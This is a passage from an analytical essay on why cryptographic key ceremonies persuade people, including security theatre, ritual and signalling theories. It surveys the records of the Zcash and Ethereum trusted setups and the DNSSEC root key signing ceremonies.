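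Power's critique concerns checks that are too shallow, while security theatre can involve no useful check at all. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* (Glaskowsky, 2008) credits the security writer Bruce Schneier with coining the term. *Security Theater* (Mother Jones, 2009) quotes a definition of it as measures that make people feel more secure without doing anything to improve their security, such as photo ID checks at the doors of office buildings.

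Schneier (2007) had already conceded, in *In Praise of Security Theater*, that such measures can be worthwhile. He describes a maternity ward that put an electronic tag on every baby's ankle to prevent abductions. Over the previous 22 years, abductors had taken about one American baby in 375,000, so he thinks the tags were there mainly to calm the mothers. He also defends the posting of soldiers with unloaded guns in American airports after the attacks of 2001. In both cases people felt less safe than they were, and the measure made their sense of safety more accurate.

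This defence works only if somebody knows the actual risk. Hospitals have figures for abductions, but no comparable figure exists for how often the trapdoor of a trusted setup survives. Schneier (2008), in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, stresses that people can feel secure when they aren't, as well as the reverse. Organisers who reassure the public about a trapdoor therefore cannot know whether they are correcting a needless fear or creating false confidence.

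Another of Schneier's examples, the seal on a medicine bottle, is closer to the equipment of a key ceremony. He calls these seals largely theatre because a poisoner can inject through the seal or replace it well enough to fool a careless buyer. The numbered bags at a signing ceremony are harder to replace, but finding out whether someone could open and reseal one without leaving a mark takes laboratory testing, which viewers of the livestream cannot do. If ceremonies work as theatre, untrained viewers should trust a good bag and a bad one equally, as long as they look the same.

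### Ellison's ceremony and the anthropologist's ritual

Security engineers mean something more practical by the word "ceremony". Carl Ellison, in a definition reproduced on the Shostack + Friends Blog, calls a ceremony secure if it withstands both ordinary attacks and attempts to trick its human participants. He warned that some secure protocols can only lead to insecure ceremonies. He thought the main remaining task was to model how those participants remember and process information, and suggested leaving it to psychologists. One reader of the post objected that this treats people as individuals without social context.

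Blaze (2004) had looked at everyday customs in a similar way in *Toward a Broader View of Security Protocols*. In a restaurant, the routine for ordering wine hides the price range from the guests, makes it hard for the waiter to switch the bottle, and prevents the host from later claiming to have ordered a cheaper one. Paying by card takes six steps, but Blaze shows that four would be enough, with no apparent loss of security, if diners handed over the card when they asked for the bill.

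Blaze treats a step that adds no security as a candidate for removal, but an anthropologist may see it as the most important part of the event. The Open University's *Ledger Societies & Rituals of Verification*, an essay by the legal scholar Robert Herian, quotes Roy Rappaport's definition of ritual as conventional acts of display through which participants transmit information about their own condition to themselves or one another. Rappaport also thought rituals give information sanctity, by which he meant "the quality of unquestionable truthfulness imputed by the faithful to unverifiable propositions".

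The claim that nobody kept a copy is an unverifiable proposition of this kind. An engineer can list the ways it might be false and try to make each one less likely. A successful ritual would lead people to treat it as true. Herian applies the idea to blockchains. He argues that users come to believe in the ledger partly by repeatedly checking it, and adds that checking does not guarantee that the data were good to begin with.

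The two approaches can lead to different designs. Reading a 64-character digest aloud is slow and error-prone, so an engineer might prefer to have two computers compare the files. Chwe would have a reason to keep the reading, because it lets everyone in the room know that everyone else heard the same value.

Weinberger's post includes Keith Dawson's comparison of the root ceremony to the Trial of the Pyx, at which a jury in London has tested the quality of English coins for more than seven centuries. The comparison is weaker than it looks because examining a key cannot reveal whether a second copy exists. The jury can have a sample of coins assayed, so a mint that cheated on the metal would risk discovery.

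### Manufactured assent or a costly signal

In 1664 the Royal Society expected a visit from the King, and Christopher Wren worried about what to show him. A serious experiment might be dull, and the occasion called for "something of pomp", but Wren did not want a mere conjuring trick. Organisers of key ceremonies also have to make a serious procedure impressive without reducing it to a show, and people disagree about whether they should try. Some regard it as a defect if a ceremony persuades people who cannot check it, while others think those people are responding sensibly to a signal.

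The case against ceremonies is that a dishonest organiser can copy the secret first and then hire the same guards, buy the same safe and burn the same laptops as an honest one. If both would hold the same ceremony, viewers can't tell from watching which one is in charge. A viewer who gave even odds on the organiser's honesty beforehand should still give even odds afterwards. If the ceremony makes viewers more confident, the organisers have manufactured their assent.

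A public ceremony can be evidence of honesty because a dishonest organiser would often avoid holding one. Only a dishonest organiser has anything to fear from hostile experts who read the software and recompute the transcript. Expense alone does not distinguish honest organisers from dishonest ones, since a safe costs the same whoever buys it. Viewers can reason from this difference in exposure without knowing any cryptography. Suppose that 80% of honest organisers would agree to the scrutiny, but only 20% of dishonest ones. If a viewer starts with even odds, an organiser's agreement moves them to 4 to 1 in favour of honesty. If the experts would detect and publicise half of all frauds, and never raise a false alarm, their silence afterwards increases the odds to 8 to 1.

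The experts' silence is informative only if they looked, could have detected any fraud, and would have been heard. Foom's faulty key, for example, was public for months before anyone acted on it. Organisers can also invite experts who are unlikely to object. Boyle's three mathematicians were eminent, but he chose them himself and counted it an honour to know them.

The signal is therefore most useful against frauds that leave traces, such as a dropped contribution or a doctored program. Trail of Bits could publish its forged proof within two weeks because it could examine and attack the verifier that Google relied on. The critics are right about copied secrets, because experts have close to no chance of detecting one. Their silence then adds nothing, and the odds stay at 4 to 1 at best. The odds return to 1 to 1 if cheats realise this and agree to the scrutiny as readily as honest organisers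 do.

Weinberger is unsure whether trust needs a ceremony. He writes "Trust won't anchor itself" and then adds that this is contestable. Most people use domain names every day without having heard of the root ceremony, so their trust may owe more to habit and the absence of any disaster than to the ceremony.

### Predictions that evidence could test

Organisers can decide who watches, whether experts may object, and whether outsiders take part. The explanations have different implications for each choice.

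| Explanation | Who has to watch | Must experts be able to object? | Does taking part add confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | people who depend on one another, in each other's sight | no | yes, if others can see it |
| Witnessing | a few credible people, who then report in detail | yes | yes, but few will do it |
| Audit as ritual | nobody, if the public knows that a check took place | no | no |
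| Security theatre | the people who are worried | no | no |
| Costly signal | experts who could detect a fraud | yes | only if it provides new evidence |

A researcher could show the same recording to several groups and change only what they know about it. If viewers became more confident on learning that thousands of others had watched live, this would support Chwe's theory. If they became more confident on learning that a known critic had been in the room and free to interrupt, this would support both the witnessing and costly signal theories. To distinguish between those two, the researcher could tell some viewers that the critic had no access to the software. An eminent witness might still lend credibility, but the critic's silence would be a much weaker signal.

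The effect of taking part is harder to test fairly. Contributors to a trusted setup can rely on having deleted their own share, so any extra confidence they have would not show that the ritual had an effect. A signing ceremony allows a fairer comparison, because someone who reads a serial number aloud learns no more about whether a copy of the key exists than someone who hears it. If readers leave more confident than listeners, better evidence cannot explain the difference.

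## The record of trusted setups: Zcash, Ethereum and some forty others

The people who ran trusted setups did so to generate parameters, not to test theories of persuasion. Their records show how many contributions arrived, what precautions people took and, in a few cases, what a participant thought of the ceremony afterwards. Between 2016 and 2023 the largest ceremonies grew from six contributions to more than 141,000. This growth addressed the complaint that outsiders had to trust a handful of people, but made it harder to tell who had taken part.

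### Zcash, October 2016

Zcash launched on 28 October 2016, five days after the ceremony that produced its parameters ended. Zooko Wilcox, chief executive of the company behind the currency, was one of the six participants and chose the other five from people he trusted. His account, Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony*, identifies four of them. Andrew Miller was a computer scientist who advised Zcash, and Peter Van Valkenburgh was director of research at Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group. Derek Hinch worked for the security firm NCC Group, which Wilcox had secretly hired. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, had expressed doubts about the plan, and Wilcox told him that taking part would put him in the best position to criticise it. The sixth participant appeared only as "John Dobbertin". Wilcox invented that name, and aliases for Hinch and Todd, so that an eavesdropper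 would not know whom else to attack.

Each participant bought a new computer and removed its wireless hardware and hard disk before switching it on. This machine generated the participant's share of the secret and never connected to a network. A second machine exchanged messages with the coordinator, and the participant carried data between the two machines on write-once DVDs. An intruder who used a disc to take over the first machine could not have erased that disc afterwards.

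Zcash's own log of the weekend survives in a copy on the website of Bitzec, another cryptocurrency project. After the participants had committed to their secrets, the parameters went round the group three times. A turn took about an hour in the first round, two hours in the second and 40 minutes in the third, which makes 22 hours for six people. With the coordinator's own calculations and some delays, the process took about 27 hours. Each participant worked for less than four of them and spent the rest guarding a laptop. (Wang and colleagues give six days in one place and two in another. They contrast this with 2.5 hours for Zcash's second ceremony, but that was the time each contributor needed, and the ceremony went on for months.)

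The log records mishaps openly. During three rehearsals, DVD drives failed, a network connection dropped and a boot disc malfunctioned, and the engineers changed the software each time. Just before the ceremony, they had to issue new discs because a serious flaw in Linux had been disclosed. On the day, "Dobbertin" registered twice by mistake, and Wilcox, who had no wired connection, ran the networking program on his personal laptop. None of this exposed a secret, because the design already treated every networked machine as compromised. Such details, like Boyle's reports of leaking pumps, may make the rest of the account easier to believe.

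Participants only had to switch off the first machine to destroy their share. Wang and colleagues write that every laptop was then physically destroyed, but according to Zcash's log, each participant could choose whether to destroy the hardware or have it examined. Wilcox and his brother destroyed theirs, and Fortune (2017) describes them cutting up the computer with an angle grinder and burning the pieces in a fire pit. The fire probably added little security, but it made the destruction easy to show on camera.

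### What a witness could vouch for

Wilcox invited a journalist, Morgen Peck, to his station in a hotel room in Boulder, Colorado. In her report for IEEE Spectrum, *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story*, she wrote that she could confirm that the computer was new, that nobody sneaked in to tamper with it while she was watching, and that the memory chips ended up in the fire. But she could not judge the software, because she lacked the training and the company kept the code secret until the ceremony was over.

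That secrecy made it harder for an attacker to prepare, but it also meant only a few people inside the company had reviewed the code. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist in Lausanne, told Peck that only the secret shares should have needed hiding.

Peck was there as an outside observer to make the ceremony more credible, but her phone became its most suspicious device. On the first evening it began playing the audio of the participants' video call, which she had not knowingly joined. An initial examination did not explain why. Eran Tromer, who co-invented Zcash's protocol and had once stolen a key by recording the sounds of a laptop, thought it extremely unlikely that the phone could have picked up anything useful, and the ceremony continued.

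Some people remained unconvinced. Greg Slepak, the founder of an email security firm, complained in CoinDesk's *Zcash and the Art of Security Theater* (2016) that the other seven billion people on the planet had to trust the six participants. He thought intelligence agencies had the means and a motive to compromise all six. Alessandro Chiesa, who co-invented the design behind Zcash, called that a "vanishing possibility". Neither could point to evidence, and Wilcox admitted that there could be none. In his own account, he conceded that all six could have colluded and staged the ceremony, including the video, as "a stage-magic trick".

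Wilcox spoke to CoinDesk of a "half-life of doubt". He expected people to have less reason to suspect the ceremony the longer the currency ran without a theft, with more and more money at stake. This reasoning works only for fraud that somebody would notice, and because Zcash can hide the amounts people pay, a careful counterfeiter might never be caught. Wilcox recognised this and said he would argue for an upgrade that let anyone measure the total supply of coins.

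"John Dobbertin" turned out to be Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor who leaked details of mass surveillance in 2013. *Edward Snowden says he's the mystery man* (Locke, 2022) reported this after a video leaked in April 2022. Wang and colleagues cite his and Todd's participation as a safeguard against collusion by the Zcash team. They may be right, but Snowden's involvement could not have reassured anyone who bought the currency in 2016, because it became public only after Zcash had replaced the parameters he helped make.

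### Peter Todd's account, and why he withdrew it

Todd did his part of the ceremony while driving a rented car through an area of British Columbia with poor mobile reception, with the laptop in a cardboard box lined with tin foil. He then put on a gas mask and burned the laptop with a propane torch. His 28-page post about the ceremony began by warning readers that they were trusting him and five others not to collude, and that he had no way to prove they hadn't.

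He told CoinDesk there was a 50% to 90% chance that he had finished without being compromised. If each of the six participants had independently had a 50% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker got every share would have been one in 64. If each had had a 10% chance, it would have been one in a million.

Todd later decided that the ceremony had lacked independence, and withdrew the post. In a later talk, *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, he apologised for having told a good story about cars and tin foil when he did not know what his laptop had been running. All six participants had started their computers from the same disc. It held an entire operating system, including hundreds of megabytes of ready-made programs that nobody could realistically inspect. The compiler, which turns source code into a working program, had been released only the day before. Anyone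 who had tampered with these components could have collected all six secrets, even if every participant was honest.

Zcash had published a script so that outsiders could rebuild the disc and compare it with the original. According to Todd, people who tried found a broken web address and an instruction to use the latest "stable" compiler, so the result changed with each new compiler release. He took this as a sign that the team did not care enough about being checked.

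Todd offered no evidence that anyone had tampered with the software. He argued that the available evidence, including his own, concerned the wrong thing. He even said he might now prefer a setup by a single party who openly asked to be trusted. That would be less secure, because six people running the same disc still protect against five who choose to cheat. But he objected to what the public had been told, and used the term "security theater" for it. Wilcox's decision to invite a critic did produce public criticism, but Todd, who had been free to watch everything except the code, made what he thought was the main weakness his central complaint only after the ceremony was over.

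### Zcash, 2017 to 2018

Zcash's second ceremony used the protocol that lets contributors come and go. The non-profit Zcash Foundation hosted the first phase from November 2017 to April 2018, which received 87 contributions. Electric Coin Company hosted the second from May to early August, which received 91. The company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC* puts the number of people involved at nearly 200, including those who developed, coordinated or reviewed the work.

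People volunteered for the first phase on a public mailing list or by writing to the coordinator. *Conclusion of the Powers of Tau Ceremony* (ebfull and Davies, 2018) explains that the organisers encouraged them to publish a statement afterwards of what they had done, and most did. Some of the work at least partly answered Todd's main objection. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda wrote a separate version of the software in another programming language, which several contributors used, and a developer called Devrandom created a more trustworthy way to build the original.

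Andrew Miller and Ryan Pierce made the best-known contribution. They flew in a plane with a piece of graphite from the core of the Chernobyl reactor and used a Geiger tube to turn its radiation into random digits. In CoinDesk's *Latest Zcash Ceremony Used Chernobyl Waste*, Miller explained that a ceremony for disposing of cryptographic toxic waste might as well use the real thing. Radioactive decay is a good source of randomness, but any number that an attacker can't guess or observe works equally well. Todd had made his number in 2016 by mashing keys on a keyboard. He suggested in his talk that the signals from a device like Pierce's would be easy to tap, and that people who saw it would wonder what kind of security this was.

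*Hidden in Plain Sight* describes contributors who worked in the crowds of New York City, paid in cash, moved about unpredictably and asked New Yorkers what they thought about privacy. *Powers of Tau Operational Writeup*, by str4d, reports that one contribution arrived with an invalid value and did not match the digest noted earlier. The copy on the USB stick had the same fault, so the upload was not to blame. Either the computer had written the file incorrectly or somebody had compromised the computer, and str4d could not tell which. The checks could detect the damaged file, but not an intruder who copied the secret without changing the file.

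Having more contributors was a selling point. Miller argued that as their number grew, it became implausible that someone had compromised them all. When the first phase had only just begun, CoinDesk (2017) reported that "hundreds or thousands of people participated", but the phase closed the following April with 87 contributions. The Block's *Ethereum mixer Tornado Cash completes its trusted set-up ceremony* (2020) reports that in May 2020 the team behind Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of payments, announced that its setup was "by far the largest" to date, with 1,114 contributions.

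### Ethereum, 2023

Ethereum's ceremony was much larger. Ethereum is a blockchain that runs programs as well as handling payments, and much of its traffic comes from rollups, separate networks that process transactions in bulk and post the data back to it. The ceremony produced parameters for a cheaper way to post that data. A rollup publishes a large bundle of data, called a blob, with a KZG commitment, a short value tied to the blob's contents. Computers on the network can then check that the data are available without each downloading everything.

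The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, accepted contributions from 13 January to 8 August 2023. In those 208 days it received 141,416, about one every two minutes. Most people needed only a web browser. They signed in and waited in an online lobby until the server picked them at random, and then the page ran the calculation. People who signed in with an Ethereum address made 93% of the contributions, and users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, made the rest.

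An Ethereum address initially needed three or four past transactions to qualify (the foundation's own pages differ). The requirement rose to 128 when general contributions reopened in mid-April, then halved four times, reaching 8 by the end of June. Only transactions from before the ceremony counted, so someone who heard about it and opened an Ethereum account to join could never qualify that way.

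For the first half of April, the foundation closed the ceremony to the public and gave longer slots to 14 special contributions. Two were new pieces of software, and the rest drew their randomness from unusual sources, including a satellite, a marble machine, lightning, a chemical explosion, the noise of Sydney and a dog's dinner. The Ethereum Foundation's *KZG Summoning Ceremony Timeline* invited people to "make a performance out of their contribution". The foundation wanted these performances mostly for practical reasons. Some contributors used isolated machines that they later destroyed. Many documented what they did under their own names, and a fault in the official website's random numbers would not have affected their contributions.

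The foundation also offered grants of up to $10,000 for independent versions of the software. Wang and colleagues count ten resulting versions and call the ceremony a model in this respect. But the versions were not fully independent, because four of the seven command-line programs on the foundation's list rely on the same cryptographic library, blst.

Two firms audited the project. SECBIT Labs checked that the cryptographic code matched its specification. Sigma Prime examined the coordinating server for faults that could crash it, disrupt the queue or shut out participants. The foundation notes that the latest version of the website differs in minor ways from the one Sigma Prime reviewed.

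The final transcript is 242 megabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Anyone can download it, compare its digest with the published one and rerun the checks. The foundation gave people who had done so a way to announce it on Twitter, and described the announcements as "social proof of success". They were useful to the many users who would never run the checks, who could see that others reported doing so, but a tweet is not evidence that its author ran them.

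### Counting contributions and counting people

After the ceremony, the foundation admitted that many contributions had come from linked addresses controlled by a single person or organisation. Its analysis of the transcript and blockchain activity left no doubt about this. It warned other projects planning an airdrop, a giveaway of new tokens to past users, not to treat the list of contributors as a list of distinct people. The hope of receiving tokens could explain why someone would contribute fifty times, although the foundation does not say so.

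The repeat entries did not weaken security, because no number of them could remove a secret that an honest person had already contributed. But they make the total a much poorer measure of public participation.

Even so, people soon began treating the total as a count of individuals. PSE's *Retrospective* (2025), by the Ethereum Foundation team that built the website, celebrates "141,416 contributors worldwide".

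Contributors who had signed in with an Ethereum address could claim a commemorative token, a digital badge with the transcript's digest around its border. They claimed more than 76,000 tokens, less than 60% of those they were eligible for. The foundation also advises against using the tokens to count people, because someone with ten addresses could claim ten tokens.

In an earlier setup, contributions far outnumbered contributors without any cheating. In 2021 a payment project named Zkopru invited people to contribute to 16 circuits, each of which needed its own parameters. PSE's *Zkopru Trusted Setup Completed* (2021) reports 5,147 contributions "albeit 'only' by 369 individuals", an average of 14 each. The organisers called it the largest setup ever "by some metrics".

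### The summoning of Dankshard

Ethereum's organisers openly presented the ceremony as a ritual. It served an upgrade that was a step towards a design called danksharding. Their announcement turned this into a legend of a land troubled by high fees, where the people must summon a being called DankShard. The Ethereum Foundation described the ceremony as "a coordinated public ritual" and told readers that their participation mattered "beyond the technical output". Its code repository lists "a meaningful narrative in a simple interface" among the project's aims. PSE was pleased that its designers had made taking part feel "more like a sacred ritual than collective math".

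Todd feared that people would mistake burnt laptops for proof. This theatre is different, because nobody could take a story about a spirit for a security argument. The announcement also explained the one-honest-participant assumption in plain terms, including that a bug in every version of the software would defeat it. But it claimed that the ceremony's credibility depended on many contributions by varied routes, so the organisers clearly expected the crowd of participants to persuade people as well as protect the parameters.

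*Machine politics* (Rennie, 2022) offers a cultural explanation. (The essay belongs to a 2022 journal volume but discusses later events.) Ellie Rennie, who studies digital communities at RMIT University in Australia, borrows from John Hartley and Jason Potts the idea that the function of culture is to form "we"-groups, whose members share stories and symbols that tell them whom they can cooperate with and give them a common stock of knowledge. She opens with the call to summon DankShard and lists the ceremony among the human practices that have grown up around Ethereum, along with developers' meetings and online forums.

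The ceremony is only a passing example for her. She is most interested in the "we"-group of validators, the computers that vote on which transactions are valid. Their owners put down a deposit and lose some or all of it if the machine fails to do its work or breaks the rules. In her view, continually sorting good machines from bad produces the shared facts on which everything else depends, including the human customs. If she is right, the ceremony expressed an existing community and did little to create one. The entry rules fit that reading, since they admitted only people with a history on Ethereum or GitHub.

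The foundation recorded contributors' logins, tokens and tweets, but these records don't show whether anyone trusted Ethereum more after taking part.

### What Ethereum does with the result

Ethereum began using the parameters in March 2024, and in 2026 its rollups still depend on them whenever they post blobs. Someone who knew the trapdoor could get the network to accept a false statement about a blob's contents. The larger worry now is that a quantum computer could compute the trapdoor from the published string.

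The Ethereum Foundation's roadmap therefore includes blobs that would resist quantum attack. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the developers plan to finish the overhaul of the network by 2029, with full migration taking several more years. In the latest step, in November 2026, the foundation's researchers settled on a single hash function for the upgrade (Danga, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*). It builds on one that Ethereum already uses. The developers have not yet made a final decision on what will replace KZG commitments. A method based on hash functions would have no trapdoor, so it would not require another ceremony.

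### Some forty others

Most trusted setups attracted far less attention. Wang and colleagues searched the web for powers-of-tau ceremonies, going through 18 pages of results and using the Internet Archive where project pages had disappeared. Their table lists some forty ceremonies, ranging from that of DeGate, a cryptocurrency exchange, with 5 contributions, to Ethereum's, with nearly seven times as many as all the others combined. The median is 89 contributions, close to the figures for Zcash's second ceremony, and a dozen ceremonies had fewer than 20.

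Much of the variation comes from how much work a contribution takes, as a selection from their figures shows.

| Setup | Data per contributor | Time per contributor | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGate | 370 GB | 14 hours | 5 |
| Hermez | 92 GB | 9 hours | 6 |
| Perpetual Powers of Tau | 97 GB | 24 hours | 80 |
| Zcash 2017–18, first phase | 1.1 GB | 2.5 hours | 87 |
| Fractal Cash | 17.4 MB | 2 minutes | 7 |
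| ZK Ticket | 3.6 MB | 2.5 minutes | 17 |
| Tornado Cash | 10.6 MB | 3 seconds | 1,114 |
| Ethereum | 7.2 MB | 3 minutes | 141,416 |

Few people will contribute to a ceremony that requires 14 hours and 370 gigabytes of disk space, but making the task easy does not guarantee many contributors. Contributing to Fractal Cash's ceremony took two minutes, yet it received only seven contributions. Ethereum's ceremony attracted many people, but it also had a large community, a translated website, grants, months of publicity and perhaps the chance of an airdrop.

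Wang and colleagues propose five properties of an ideal ceremony, abbreviated ADOPT. It should be available, meaning that it runs long enough and nobody can block it by flooding the server. It should be decentralised, with no coordinator who could turn people away, and open to anyone who wants to contribute. It should be persistent, with records that remain accessible for later checking or extension. It should also be transparent about its procedures, operators and file formats, in enough detail for a stranger to write compatible software.

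None of the ceremonies had all five. Decentralisation was the main obstacle, since even Ethereum relied on one server to pass the parameters along. Relying on one server is tolerable if contributors check that their entry is in the final transcript. Missing records are worse, because nobody can verify a ceremony without them. In 15 of the table's 39 entries, at least part of the transcript is no longer publicly available, and some projects have lost even the final result. Many projects also documented the process so poorly that contributors had to run the organisers' own program, which is what Todd complained about.

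The setups are also not fully independent. Sixteen of them started from the same string, the Perpetual Powers of Tau after its 54th contribution. This first-phase ceremony has been open since 2019, and anyone who distrusts it can add a contribution before building on it. Sharing a string saves each project a great deal of work, but if all 54 contributors had been compromised, all sixteen projects would have inherited the trapdoor. PSE relates that one member of its team ran the ceremony by hand and that his departure created problems, which the team solved by writing the procedures down.

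Wang and colleagues conclude by recommending that contributors work only on new machines that never connect to a network, and that ceremonies be open to everyone. The two recommendations are hard to follow together. People who contributed through Ethereum's website used whatever internet-connected computer they had. The Zcash participants of 2016 took far greater care, but there were only six of them. Ethereum compromised by letting the public contribute through a browser and setting aside two weeks for people willing to go to more trouble.

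### Who took part, and who did not

The great majority of contributors to these setups already used or built cryptocurrencies. All six of Zcash's first participants had professional ties to cryptocurrency, privacy or computer security. The organisers of the 2017 phase describe its contributors as cryptographers and members of "the crypto and cryptocurrency communities". Zkopru's organisers were surprised that most contributions had arrived before they announced the ceremony on Twitter, when they had mentioned it only in chat groups about Ethereum and zero-knowledge proofs.

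Ethereum's ceremony came closest to a public event, and its announcement appeared in seven languages. But according to the ceremony's website, the Ethereum Foundation's *KZG Ceremony*, contributors needed an Ethereum address or GitHub account "with an established history" and could not use a phone. These rules excluded anyone without a computer or new to the field. The foundation published no figures on contributors' countries, ages or occupations, so there is little evidence for calling the ceremony "worldwide".

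There was a reasonable case for a turnout made up mostly of cryptocurrency users. They were most of the people who would lose money if the parameters were bad, so they had the strongest reason to contribute and to check. For a system that governs people who never chose to use it, the same turnout would leave out most of those affected.

The general public was mainly an audience for these ceremonies. Zcash's six participants may have reached the largest audience outside the field, through an episode about them on Radiolab, an American public radio programme. Ethereum's ceremony drew 141,416 contributions, but the interviews and talks that the Ethereum Foundation lists for it all come from cryptocurrency podcasts and events.

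## The record of the DNSSEC root key ceremonies

The ceremonies that sign the root of the internet's naming system began in 2010, six years before Zcash's first setup, and the sixty-second took place in August 2026. They affect far more people than any trusted setup, because almost everyone online uses domain names. They are also better evidence of how a ceremony holds up over time, because the same organisation has repeated the procedure through a jammed safe, a pandemic and two changes of key, while most trusted setups happened only once.

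### Why the root needs a key with nothing above it

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Most devices send their lookups to a resolver, a server that an internet provider or a company such as Google usually runs. To find www.example.org for the first time, a resolver queries a root server for the location of the .org servers, then queries one of those for the location of the example.org servers, and finally queries one of those for the address. The protocol dates from the early 1980s, and resolvers originally had no reliable way to detect forged answers.

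DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS answers. The operator of example.org signs its own records, the operator of .org publishes a signed digest of example.org's key, and the root zone (the top level of DNS) contains a signed digest of .org's key. A validating resolver, which checks signatures, can follow this chain from any address it receives up to the root.

The chain ends at the root. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains that no higher level exists where the root's key could be published and vouched for. A resolver must therefore have the key before it sends its first query. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, calls this key the trust anchor. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, software makers often deliver it with their regular updates. Someone who stole the matching private key could sign a false list of servers for .com, and any validating resolver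 that received the list would accept it.

### Three months of signatures at a time

Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone, must re-sign the zone's data whenever they change. A key locked in a safe would be impractical for such frequent use, so the root has two kinds of key. Verisign generates a zone signing key (ZSK), uses it for daily signing and replaces it every quarter. The root key signing key (KSK) signs only the list of the root's current public keys. Resolvers hold the KSK as their trust anchor and learn the ZSK from the signed list.

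At a typical ceremony, the KSK signs all the lists for a coming quarter. Each quarter has nine slots of about ten days, with a separate signature for each. The signatures for neighbouring slots overlap by at least five days, so a small delay in switching does no harm (Verisign, in CircleID, 2023). In the first and last slots, the list contains two ZSKs, because resolvers may still have data that the outgoing one signed.

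Verisign publishes each signature when its date arrives, and the KSK stays in its safe until the next ceremony. This limits the damage if someone steals the working key, because resolvers stop accepting it once the lists that include it expire. It also lets a ceremony start late without anyone outside noticing.

### The ceremony of 12 August 2026

The August ceremony, at ICANN's facility in El Segundo, California, prepared the first change of the key signing key (KSK) in eight years. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* gives the timetable and the published files, and participants in other ceremonies have described the usual procedure.

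Guests checked in from 11:30 a.m., and the ceremony began at 1 p.m. A staff member of LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, takes part in the ceremonies. According to LACNIC, people reach the ceremony room by passing checks that include access cards and fingerprint and retina scanners. ICANN employees carry out the work in an inner area while the witnesses watch. Everyone follows a script that IANA publishes beforehand, and completed steps are marked on a copy with witnesses' initials and the times.

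One safe contains the smartcards that activate the hardware security module (HSM), each in its own locked box. The other contains the HSM and the laptop that sends it instructions. A staff member who knows the combination opens the first safe, and the outside representatives unlock their boxes with metal keys and take out their cards. The participants check each bag's seal and serial number before anyone opens it.

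The laptop starts from a read-only DVD, and IANA publishes the disc's full contents (614 megabytes) and their digest, so anyone can download the same software and compare. Zcash's participants in 2016 also started their machines from a common disc, and Peter Todd later complained that nobody could realistically inspect it. Few people could inspect the DNSSEC disc either, but a doctored copy would do less damage because the private key stays inside the HSM. Malicious software on the laptop could not simply copy the key, although it might cause the HSM to sign something extra.

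Three representatives' cards are enough to activate the HSM. The audit log of the device named 7W begins at 21:12 UTC, more than an hour after the scheduled start. Verisign's representative supplies a file with the public ZSKs for the quarter. To confirm that the laptop has the file Verisign sent, the representative reads the file's digest aloud while the others compare it with the one on the screen. The representative reads it as words from the PGP word list, which has a word for each of the 256 values a byte can take, so a 32-byte digest becomes 32 words. Words of two and three syllables alternate, which helps listeners notice if the representative skips a word or swaps two adjacent words.

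In the signing that followed, the KSK would normally have signed one set of lists, but IANA published four signing logs. Their labels refer to lettered phases of the key change. In phase D, the new key was on the list but the old one still signed it. The change in October would start phase E. The last column gives the apparent purpose of each set.

| Log begins (UTC) | IANA's label | What the signatures would allow |
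|---|---|---|
| 22:01 | Forward, D to E | switching to the new key in October |
| 22:07 | Back-out, E to D | returning to the old key after the switch |
| 22:12 | Extend, D to D | postponing the switch |
| 22:17 | Back-out, C to C | going on with the new key off the list |

All four runs began within sixteen minutes, in a ceremony scheduled for four hours. The witnesses saw the KSK used to authorise a change, its reversal and its postponement. The decision about which set to publish was to be made later, outside the room.

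The participants were also due to destroy two old HSMs, 5W and 6W, that day, and IANA has published a certificate confirming that their critical components were destroyed. At the end of a ceremony, the equipment and cards go back into sealed bags and then into the safes. The timetable allowed half an hour to discuss what had gone well or badly.

IANA has since published the annotated script, the logs and the footage from three audit cameras, at 3.8 gigabytes each. In February 2026, such files were online eight days after the ceremony, according to a notice by IANA's key manager (Foley, 2026). IANA also films less prominent work. Its *Root KSK Ceremony 61* includes scripts and recordings of maintenance on both safes the day before the April ceremony, and its *Root KSK Ceremony 60* has footage of an HSM's acceptance testing. These may be more useful to a suspicious expert than recordings of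 the ceremony itself, since a repair or a delivery is a good opportunity to tamper with equipment.

The public can watch too. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* describes the ceremony as a public event, offers a few places in the room and recommends that observers read the draft script first. IANA's pages for the 2026 ceremonies link to the recordings but give no audience figures, so the broadcasts may have thousands of viewers or a few dozen. Chwe's explanation of why ceremonies persuade people depends on how many are watching.

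### What the fourteen representatives can and cannot do

The outsiders who unlock the cards are called trusted community representatives. According to LACNIC, fourteen representatives have this role, seven for El Segundo and seven for the other site in Culpeper, Virginia, and at least three must attend each ceremony. A separate group of representatives keeps what is needed to restore the key from a backup if a disaster destroys the equipment.

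Each of the fourteen representatives takes home a metal key to a small box inside someone else's safe, not the root key or any piece of it. LACNIC's representative explains that he can open the box but doesn't know the safe's combination, while the person who knows the combination can't open the boxes. Even all fourteen together couldn't sign anything with their keys alone. At a ceremony, the representatives don't operate the signing software. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by another representative, stresses that ICANN staff do the signing and that the representatives never handle the cryptographic key material.

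Crypto officers can mostly only object or refuse. They can decline to hand over a card, point out a broken seal or refuse to initial a step. If five of the seven at a site stayed away, the ceremony there could not go ahead as scripted. The officers have no vote on which keys Verisign submits or when ICANN changes the key signing key (KSK).

They also make it harder for staff to use the key in secret. ICANN's employees control the building and the safes, so a determined group of them could force three of the boxes, but the representatives would find damaged locks or torn bags at the next ceremony. This protection depends on the representatives returning regularly and on the bags being difficult to reseal.

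LACNIC's representative writes that the HSM "cannot work without us" and that this guarantees community monitoring of the root. APNIC's representative is more reserved. He praises the professionalism of ICANN's staff but also describes small repairs to the procedure, such as a plastic shield that stops people from inspecting a memory card's contacts. These admissions make his praise more credible, although both men hold an honoured position in the arrangement they describe.

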